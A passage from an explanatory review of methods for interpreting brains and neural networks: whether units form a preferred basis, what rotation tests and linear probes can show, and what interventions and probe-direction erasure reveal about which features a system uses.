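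*Back to the Feature* (Kleinman and Goldstein, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses sparse features to tell brain areas apart. It analyses recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people listened to a story. With a language model's ordinary dimensions, different areas and moments appeared to rely on much the same features. With SAE features and lasso, different subsets of features predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus than in the inferior frontal gyrus, and different subsets predicted activity before a word began than after.

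These differences are useful clues to what each area responds to, but the contrast between features before and after a word still needs the control that Schönmann and colleagues used. Running the same sparse analysis on the recorded speech would show whether the "before" features reflect anything more than the relations between neighbouring words.

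## Whether a system's own units form a preferred basis

Sparse autoencoders have to learn their directions, and different training runs learn different ones. Every brain area and network also has native axes, one for each neuron or unit, which don't have to be learned. If these axes are special, we might be able to use them to favour some feature sets over others without the sparsity assumption behind autoencoders and decompositions like that of Marvi and colleagues. If they are arbitrary, we learn no more about an area from the tuning of a single neuron than from that of a random mixture of neurons.

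### Population geometry and single-unit tuning

Many researchers treat the native axes as arbitrary. They think the geometry of the population matters, meaning the distances between its activity patterns for different stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) set out the mathematics behind this view in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*. The tuning of the neurons determines the geometry, but populations with different tuning can have the same geometry. Like the second moment G, the geometry determines what a downstream neuron with access to the whole population could read. Kriegeskorte and Wei themselves recommend studying both tuning and geometry.

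Some evidence from fMRI fits the population view. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found that people's visual cortices share many dimensions, but most appear only after a separate rotation for each person. Only about the ten strongest dimensions had similar locations across people. This suggests that most of the shared information is spread over many voxels. But reordering voxels is also a rotation, so two people could have voxels with identical tuning in different places and still need a rotation to reveal the dimensions they share.

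The opposing view is that a rotated population is not equivalent to the original in practice, because much of the processing in a brain or network acts on single units. Suppose two units receive the inputs (1, 1) for one image and (1, −1) for another, so the patterns are 2 apart. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This gives (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are only 1 apart. If we rotate the inputs by 45° before the ReLU, they become (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0). Neither has a negative value, so the ReLU leaves them 2 apart, even though the two populations had the same geometry before it.

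The brain's sparse wiring also breaks the symmetry, as can the training algorithm in an artificial network. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each weight's update separately, so a rotated copy of a network would learn differently. Plain gradient descent scales every update equally, so it does not itself create a preferred basis.

### The rotation test

Researchers can test whether a system's axes matter by rotating them. Given two systems, X and Y, that respond to the same stimuli, they match each unit of Y with the unit of X whose responses correlate best with it, then measure each pair's correlation on new stimuli. The alignment score is the average of these correlations over Y's units. They then rotate X at random, so that each new axis mixes all of X's units, and repeat the matching. The rotation preserves every distance, so representational similarity analysis cannot detect it. If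 the score falls, X's original axes have something in common with Y's that random mixtures lack.

For example, suppose X and Y each have one unit for faces and one for places, and the two units are uncorrelated and vary equally. The alignment score is 1. After a 45° rotation of X, each axis is an equal mixture of the two units, and the score falls to 0.71. A linear regression from X would still predict Y perfectly. With 1,000 such units, a random rotation would lower the score from 1 to about 0.11. Real units are correlated with each other, so a random mixture of them usually matches a target much better than that.

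Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, show that letting every unit choose its best partner can make a large network look similar to unrelated networks. In their example, two small networks with nothing in common each match a third network perfectly because it contains copies of both. They propose a "soft" matching in which each unit in one network gives out an equal share of weight and each unit in the other must receive its full share, so no unit goes unmatched. The rotation test is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares a network with a rotated copy of itself, which has the same number of units.

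Using their measure, Khosla and Williams found that the tuning of single units recurs across networks more than expected by chance, even in deep layers.

### Vision and hearing

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for preferred axes in several brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. The axes were consistent across people, across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. Faces and food don't have the biological importance for networks that they have for people, so that importance cannot fully explain the shared axes.

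They also found that a system using the native axes needs fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and that it generalises better under biologically realistic constraints. These advantages could explain why evolution or learning would favour such axes, but do not show that either favoured them for that reason.

In fMRI, the native axes are voxels, so a positive result shows that people share kinds of neuron clusters, which is weaker than showing that they share kinds of neurons. A negative result would provide little evidence about single neurons.

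Khosla and colleagues report that their axis-sensitive scores distinguish between models of the brain that standard scores rate about equally. This supports the advice in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) to compare models with brains using the "sharpest" kind of mapping that suits the question.

### Language models

Language models are a harder case, because much research on them assumes that meaning lies in directions and not in units. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation test to 12 models from six families, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They studied the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. They averaged the activations over the words of each sentence, leaving out the first token and any final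 punctuation because these often had enormous activations that inflated the results.

The first comparison paired one model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a second copy trained from a different random seed, using 627 sentences. The average alignment was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The difference was positive for all 12 pairs. The two copies of Pythia matched each other best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

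The researchers then replaced the second model with fMRI responses to the same sentences, recorded in the language regions of nine people. The responses came from two experiments, with 384 and 243 sentences. Alignment fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other.

Finally, they used linguistic properties as targets. Some were yes-or-no labels, such as whether a made-up word had the right ending or whether a sentence was grammatical. Others were people's ratings of words, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is or how strongly it relates to touch.

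| Target | Native score minus rotated score | Positive differences |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

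The consistency is good evidence that the native axes are not completely arbitrary. The 12 out of 12 result is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because every model-to-model comparison includes Pythia-160M, and several of the models are different sizes of the same design. The brain result for the 243 sentences also depends on counting strong negative correlations as matches. When De Varda and colleagues counted only positive ones, the difference became marginal. They trace this to the late layers of GPT-2 XL, where all the units share a common direction with the same sign.

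The effect is small, however. A correlation of 0.27 explains about 7% of the variance and 0.25 explains about 6%, so a random mixture of units predicts a unit in another model almost as well as the best native unit does. The brain correlations are low even allowing for noise, which would have limited them to roughly 0.5 given the reliability of the voxels.

To see how much better other axes could be, the researchers also searched for the rotation that gave the highest score and tested it on held-out data. It beat the native axes for every model and every target. In an analysis of all the language voxels, the scores were:

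| | Random rotation | Native axes | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the native axes are about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one, so De Varda and colleagues call them "partially canonical". They report that Khosla and colleagues found the native axes much closer to the best rotation in sensory cortex and vision networks.

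The best rotation is a demanding standard for single units, especially on the linguistic properties. For a yes-or-no property, the rotation needs only one axis that points in the most predictive direction. Finding that axis is nearly the same as training a linear decoder on all the units at once, which should beat any single unit. A single rotation for all the linguistic tasks did almost as well as a separate rotation for each, but this is unsurprising because the tasks involve only 23 properties and even the smallest models have hundreds of axes. The gap between single units and the best rotation shows that single units are poor detectors of these properties, but not that the models use the rotation's axes.

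The native axes also made decoding sparser. In every model, ridge regressions from the activations to each property placed more of their total weight on a few units with the native axes than after random rotations. A later stage could therefore get much of the information from a few units. The researchers suggest that this reduces interference between computations, but they did not test this idea.

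### Why networks might share axes

The preference for native axes seems to come mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues followed five sizes of Pythia from random starting weights to the end of training, comparing two copies of each size. The average advantage of the native axes rose from 0.003, which was not significantly different from zero, to 0.014. Most of the increase came late, after about 60 billion tokens.

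In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer a mathematical reason why training on the same task might produce the same axes. They build on Cao and Yamins's earlier idea that a harder task has fewer possible solutions, so networks that solve it must resemble each other. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns the activity of one into that of the other, and strongly aligned if each unit in one matches a single unit in the other, apart from scale.

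Their main theorem shows that weak alignment can force strong alignment. Suppose a unit in network A has an input z that is negative for some images and positive for others. After the ReLU, a graph of the next layer's activity against z has a bend at z = 0. A linear map can stretch or tilt the graph, but it cannot remove the bend or move it to other images. If linear maps relate A to network B both before and after the ReLU, B must have a bend at the same images, where z = 0. Only a unit in B whose input crosses zero at those images can produce that bend, so its input must be a multiple of z.

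The argument applies only to units that the task uses, meaning that their inputs cross zero and the next layer gives their output some weight. Let d be the number of units in the layer, and let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can solve the task to a given accuracy. If A reaches that accuracy, the share of its units with a match in B is at least

m / d.

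For example, if a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 600, at least 60% of them must match. If the task requires only 50, the theorem guarantees a match for only 5%. Yamins and Nayebi argue that the ratio of required units to total units is probably not tiny for real tasks, because larger models keep improving, but they have not measured it.

A further theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned in their final layer and neither has redundant units, all their earlier layers are strongly aligned. This holds for all weights except a set so small that randomly chosen weights would almost never fall in it. Training does not choose weights at random, though, so this exception could matter. Real networks also agree only approximately in their final layers, and the error can grow with each step back through the layers. If it doubled at each of ten steps, the squared error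 in the theorem's bound would grow about a million times, and the bound could easily become too loose to guarantee anything. The paper does not calculate these growth rates for real networks.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that arguments over how best to compare models with brains are "a bit moot", because loose and strict measures should agree on hard enough tasks. This seems premature for current models, because Khosla and colleagues found that strict measures still distinguish between models that loose ones do not.

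The theory also doesn't explain the result for language models. In a transformer, it predicts shared axes inside each block's two kinds of component, but not in the residual stream, where de Varda and colleagues found them. They suggest that Adam may be the cause. Each block contains a small network called an MLP, which has a nonlinearity that acts on single units. Adam separately adjusts each weight that connects these units to the residual stream. If a few MLP units provide most of the input to one axis of the stream, that axis may inherit their tuning. This would fit the small size of the effect, but nobody has yet shown that it happens. If it does, the rotation test should find a larger effect in the MLP units.

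Experiments on smaller networks show more directly that nonlinearities can create preferred axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) designed activation functions that act along chosen directions instead of along the units. In one network with 24 units and 48 chosen directions, the trained network's activations clustered around those directions and not around the units. Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum to rule out Adam as the cause. The experiment changed only the activation function, so it is strong evidence that the activation function caused the clustering, though only in small networks trained to reproduce simple images.

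Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether shared axes help a network perform. They trained 180 networks to classify small photographs while pushing one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. The networks pushed towards the reference classified more accurately, especially when the layer was deep. But their measure, soft matching, reflects the population's geometry as well as its axes, so pushing a network away from the reference may have reduced its accuracy by disrupting the geometry. A fairer test would change the axes while keeping the geometry fixed.

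Nonlinearities are probably not the only reason units form a preferred basis. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) predicted one person's fMRI responses to photographs from several vision models, using only the most useful few per cent of units. In some vision transformers, these units predicted much better than the best few per cent of randomly rotated axes, even though the layers had no nonlinearity at their output. The effect was stronger when the same architecture was trained with captions or unlabelled images than with category labels. Training therefore matters as well as design, although the evidence comes from a single brain.

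### What a preferred axis adds to an encoding result

An axis can recur across systems without having a simple meaning. For example, a unit might respond to both dogs and car wheels in every network trained on photographs, while a unit that responds only to cheerful sentences might appear in just one network. De Varda and colleagues treat recurrence and meaning as separate questions, and their comparisons with other models and with brains test only recurrence. Their analysis of linguistic properties addresses meaning, but it shows only that some units carry more information about a property than random mixtures do, and those units may also respond to many other things.

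A poor match between units also does not show that two systems have different features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) argues that if two systems mix the same features differently across their units, comparing the units makes the systems look less alike than they are. As evidence on the other side, it mentions that some tuning, such as that of face-selective cells, is strikingly similar across individuals and species.

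For an encoding model, the main limitation is that the rotation test rotates the channels and not the features. In the model U = MW, rotating the channels by Q gives

UQ = M(WQ).

Because the weights change but the features in M do not, evidence for native axes cannot by itself favour one feature set over its rotations.

Neural recordings can favour one set of features over another if we also assume that the features a system uses are the activity profiles of its own units. Suppose neurons in many animals had either the profile (10, 0, 10) or the profile (0, 5, 5) for the three striped images. These are the two features of set A, so a researcher who accepted the assumption would have good reason to prefer set A to set B. If the profiles were instead (6, 4, 10) and (−8, 3, −5), the same reasoning would favour set B.

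Often the neurons' tuning would favor neither pair of features. Neurons in primary visual cortex prefer many different orientations, and neurons could likewise prefer many different mixtures of the two kinds of stripe. If the same twenty mixtures recurred in every animal, the tuning would be far from arbitrary, but it would not single out any pair of features.

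## What linear probes show, and whether a feature is used

Researchers often choose a property they care about and look for it in a system's activity. For example, they might train a linear probe to tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence is true. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, some weighted sum of the units' activations distinguishes true sentences from false ones. A probe can succeed in this way for many properties that are not components of the system.

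In the striped-image example, a perfect linear probe exists for each of the four features, although the activity of the three voxels has only two dimensions. Feature B1 is exactly voxel 3's response. A1 is exactly twice voxel 2's response minus voxel 1's, divided by three, and other weighted sums give A2 and B2. Probe accuracy is good evidence that a feature lies in the span of the activity profiles, but it does not show that the feature is one of the system's own components.

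### How a probe depends on coordinates

A linear probe's output is wᵀx, where x is the activation pattern and w holds the probe's weights. Suppose a researcher replaces x with Bx, where B is any invertible matrix. The weights (B⁻¹)ᵀw then give the same output as before:

((B⁻¹)ᵀw)ᵀBx = wᵀB⁻¹Bx = wᵀx.

Without a penalty, the best probe therefore makes the same predictions from either set of activations, just as an encoding model does from equivalent feature sets.

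Most matrices B would change the ridge penalty, but a rotation R leaves it alone, because

(Rw)ᵀ(Rx) = wᵀRᵀRx = wᵀx and (Rw)ᵀ(Rw) = wᵀw.

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) applies this argument to logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no properties. For any weights on the original activations, there are matching weights on the rotated activations that give the same predictions and the same penalty, so the best weights also match. The argument fails for a lasso penalty because a rotation can change the sum of the weights' absolute values.

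Suppose a network has two units. A picture of a cat gives the activations (1, 0), a picture of a dog gives (0, 1), and the probe should return 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog. With λ = 1, every version of the probe returns 0 for the dog, but the results for the cat differ:

| Activations | No penalty | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rotated by 45° | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
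| First unit multiplied by 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

After the rotation, a perfect probe needs a weight of 0.71 on each of two units instead of 1 on a single unit. The squared weights still add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 1.41, so the lasso shrinks the output more.

The last row matters in practice because researchers often divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation before fitting a probe. This changes the ridge result and makes the procedure sensitive to rotation. For example, if two uncorrelated units have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the division makes the quieter unit ten times larger relative to the other. After a 45° rotation, both axes have a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the division leaves their relative sizes unchanged. A probe may therefore do better on a network's own units than on rotated ones because of the preprocessing.

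The lasso's dependence on coordinates can help show how a property is distributed across units. Ng proved that when only a few inputs matter, the number of training examples the lasso needs grows with the logarithm of the total number of inputs. For any method that rotation does not affect, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the total number of inputs. In simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input among 1,000, the lasso made few errors, while ridge did little better than guessing. If a lasso probe learns a property from far fewer examples on the native axes than on rotated ones, the property is probably concentrated in a few units.

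### Why probe weights mislead

A successful probe's weights do not reliably show which channels carry information about the property. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that a voxel with no such information can still receive a large weight if it helps cancel noise.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example with two channels. The first records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Someone who read the weights as a map of where the signal is would wrongly conclude that both channels contain it.

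The uninformative channel can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel's correlation with the experimental condition is 0.83 and the second's is close to zero. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation to 0.92. Conversely, if two voxels carry the same information, the lasso may arbitrarily select one and give the other a weight of zero.

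Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an "activation pattern", which describes how strongly each channel reflects the probe's output. If W holds the weights of one or more probes, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels and Σₛ is that of the probes' outputs, the patterns are

A = ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹.

For a single probe, the pattern is each channel's covariance with the probe's output, divided by the output's variance. In the heartbeat example, the output is the brain signal itself. Only the first channel covaries with it, so the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be.

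This correction is right for finding where a signal appears, but it does not separate correlated properties, so a voxel that responds only to movement can still covary with the output of a face probe. Haufe and colleagues also point out that their formula gives a unique pattern for a given set of weights, but that the data can still be divided into signals in more than one way. Probes for A1 and B1 would each have a correct activation pattern, so having one is no reason to prefer either feature.

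### Control tasks

A probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech, and also gave them a control task in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference in accuracy between the two tasks the probe's selectivity.

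| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe's high accuracy on part of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could memorise almost any labelling of words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's accuracy was 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

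Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is reasonable if "encodes" means that a simple probe can read the property without much memorising. But high selectivity does not show that the property is a component. For a linear probe without a penalty, an invertible linear change of the activations leaves accuracy the same on both the real task and the control task, so selectivity does not change either.

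### Large signals and important ones

A property that is easy to find may not be the one that matters most to the system. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions about its input. One answer was a simple linear function of the input and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step was the same kind of linear classification for each. But in the layer before that step, the linear answer explained more than 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%.

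A linear probe could decode either answer from that layer without error. An encoding model with only the easy answer as a feature would explain about ten times as much variance as one with only the hard answer, although the network needed both. This is a problem for any argument that infers a feature's importance from the variance it explains, including Huth and colleagues' inference about the graded scale of animacy.

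Similarity analysis had the same bias. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy question and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues trace the bias partly to the order of learning, because the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard answer first. A network can also compute a nonlinear function in several ways, which can spread the function's signal over more dimensions.

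Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce a result that is correct once decrypted. The system uses the numbers at every step, though in a form designed to be unreadable. A failed linear probe therefore does not prove that a system lacks a property or makes no use of it. Such encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar constraints may push brains and networks towards more readable formats.

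Ordinary networks can show a milder version of the problem. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, activations for the parts of the image that contained objects affected the network's answer, even though linear probes could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those activations, but the activations no longer affected the answer.

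### From information to use

Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that calling neural activity a representation implies both that it contains information and that it serves to convey that information to other parts of the brain. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate the kinds of evidence this requires. They consider a neural response r, a feature of interest s and another feature n. H is entropy, which measures how much something varies, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

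| Claim about the response | What it means | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | The response reveals the feature | I(s; r) / H(s) |
| Specific | The feature accounts for most of the variation in the response | I(s; r) / H(r) |
| Invariant | Once we know s, n tells us nothing more about the response | 1 − I(n; r given s) / H(r given s) |
| Functional | Later processes use the information in the response | Requires causal evidence |

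The running example is a person looking at apples and deciding whether to eat them. Suppose half of the apples are ripe, half are red, and ripeness and colour are unrelated. A group of neurons responds differently to each of the four kinds of apple. The response always reveals ripeness, so its sensitivity to ripeness is 1. It contains two bits of information, only one of which is about ripeness, so its specificity is 0.5. Its invariance to colour is 0, since it also reveals colour perfectly.

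These measures help distinguish a good detector of ripeness from a response that mixes ripeness with other things, but more than one description can still fit the same response. For example, a third feature is whether an apple's colour "matches" its ripeness, which it does if the apple is red and ripe or green and unripe. The neurons are just as sensitive and specific to this feature as they are to ripeness and colour. Any two of the three features determine the third, so we cannot tell from the measures which two the neurons combine.

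Pohl and colleagues associate probe accuracy with sensitivity and encoding-model accuracy with specificity. Neither measure can establish that a response is functional, because, as they put it, "Use implies causality." For example, if activity spilled over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision, a probe could also decode ripeness there.

Interventions can provide evidence that a system uses a feature. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers stimulated neurons in area MT, a region of the monkey brain, that respond most strongly to motion in a particular direction. The monkeys became more likely to report motion in that direction. Damage to the same area impaired monkeys' perception of motion. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the brain uses MT to judge motion than any probe could provide.

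### Erasing what a probe finds

With an artificial network, researchers can intervene on any direction in activation space. A common method is to train a probe, remove its direction from the activations while the network runs, and measure how much worse the network does. If h is an activation pattern and ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edited pattern is

h − (h · ŵ)ŵ.

When researchers try to remove a property from a network, they often take a large drop in performance to mean that the network needs the property, and no drop to mean that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the procedure usually fails to remove the property.

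Jiang trained small networks to keep track of something while reading a sequence, such as how many brackets were still open or whether the number of ones so far was odd. Jiang then removed a probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on the result. In one transformer, both probes were 100% accurate. In another type of network, accuracy went from 98.7% to 98.8%. In 58 of 60 combinations of network, task and random seed, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

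For example, suppose two units carry the same property y, so their activations are (y, y), and the probe reads only the first unit. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second unit. If the rest of the network reads the first unit, its performance collapses even though y is still present. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change even though it depends on y.

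Rescaling can make the test even less informative. Suppose a probe trained on standardised activations gives two units equal weights, but their original standard deviations are 1 and 0.01. In the original coordinates, the second weight is 100 times the first. The probe's direction then lies almost entirely along a unit that barely varies, so removing that direction changes very little. In one pretrained network, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but the network lost almost all its accuracy when Jiang removed the property more thoroughly.

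The more thorough method trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing these directions from two pretrained networks reduced their accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. This is strong evidence that the networks' accuracy depended on something in the erased space. But Jiang allowed the method to remove up to 256 directions from layers with 768 or more dimensions, so it may well have removed other useful properties along with the target. It may also leave information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

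The feature fallacy returns here in a simple form. If the erased directions are the columns of a matrix B, removing them multiplies the activations by

I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ.

Replacing B with BL, where L is any invertible matrix, gives the same result, because L cancels as it did in the least-squares proof. The experiment therefore tests whether the network needs the space that the directions span, but does not show which directions within that space are the network's components.

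### Where the property is readable and where it matters

The layer with the most accurate probe is not necessarily the one where an intervention has the most effect. In every pretrained network Jiang examined, probes were most accurate several layers after the point where removing their direction did the most damage. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. A probe was 100% accurate in all 32 layers, so its accuracy could not have identified layer 5 as the one where intervening had the largest effect.

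A probe's direction also doesn't reliably show which features to change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Removing features chosen partly by their activity changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features whose directions best matched the probe's. This fits Haufe and colleagues' warning, since a probe's weights don't show how the activations vary. The result shows some of these features affect behaviour, but another training run of the autoencoder might have divided the same activity into different features.

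### What else an intervention changes

If a researcher adds a vector v to a network's activations, the output of a probe with weights w changes by wᵀv. The intervention therefore affects every feature whose probe weights are not at right angles to v, including features the researcher never considered.

In the striped-image example, raising A1 by 5 while keeping A2 fixed means adding 5, 10 and 3 to the responses of the three voxels. The same intervention raises B1 by 3 and lowers B2 by 4. Suppose an animal reports how much horizontal stripe it sees, and its report equals A1. The report rises by 5, which is consistent with the brain using A1, but also with the brain using set B to calculate 0.6 × B1 − 0.8 × B2, since that also rises by 5.

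An experiment that starts with set B would also appear to succeed. Raising B1 by 5 while keeping B2 fixed raises A1 by 3, so the animal's report rises by 3. A researcher who compared this with a random change that had little effect might conclude that the brain uses B1.

Testing more directions gives a better answer. Changing A2 alone does not affect the report, while changing either B1 or B2 alone does. The researcher can conclude that this report depends on A1 and not on A2, which fitting could not have shown. But the interventions identify only one feature. The pair A1 and A1 + A2 would describe the activity just as well as the pair A1 and A2, and the report would still depend only on A1.

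Lampinen and colleagues point out two reasons why a successful intervention may still give an incomplete account. Researchers usually choose what to change using regression, clustering or principal component analysis, so they may never test a feature that explains little variance. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other influences on behaviour and make one mechanism look like the only one.

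Different parts of a system may also use different features. If one brain area reads A1 to report horizontal stripes and another reads B1 to guide an eye movement, interventions could show that the brain uses both. A1 and B1 are not at right angles, and neither set A nor set B contains both.
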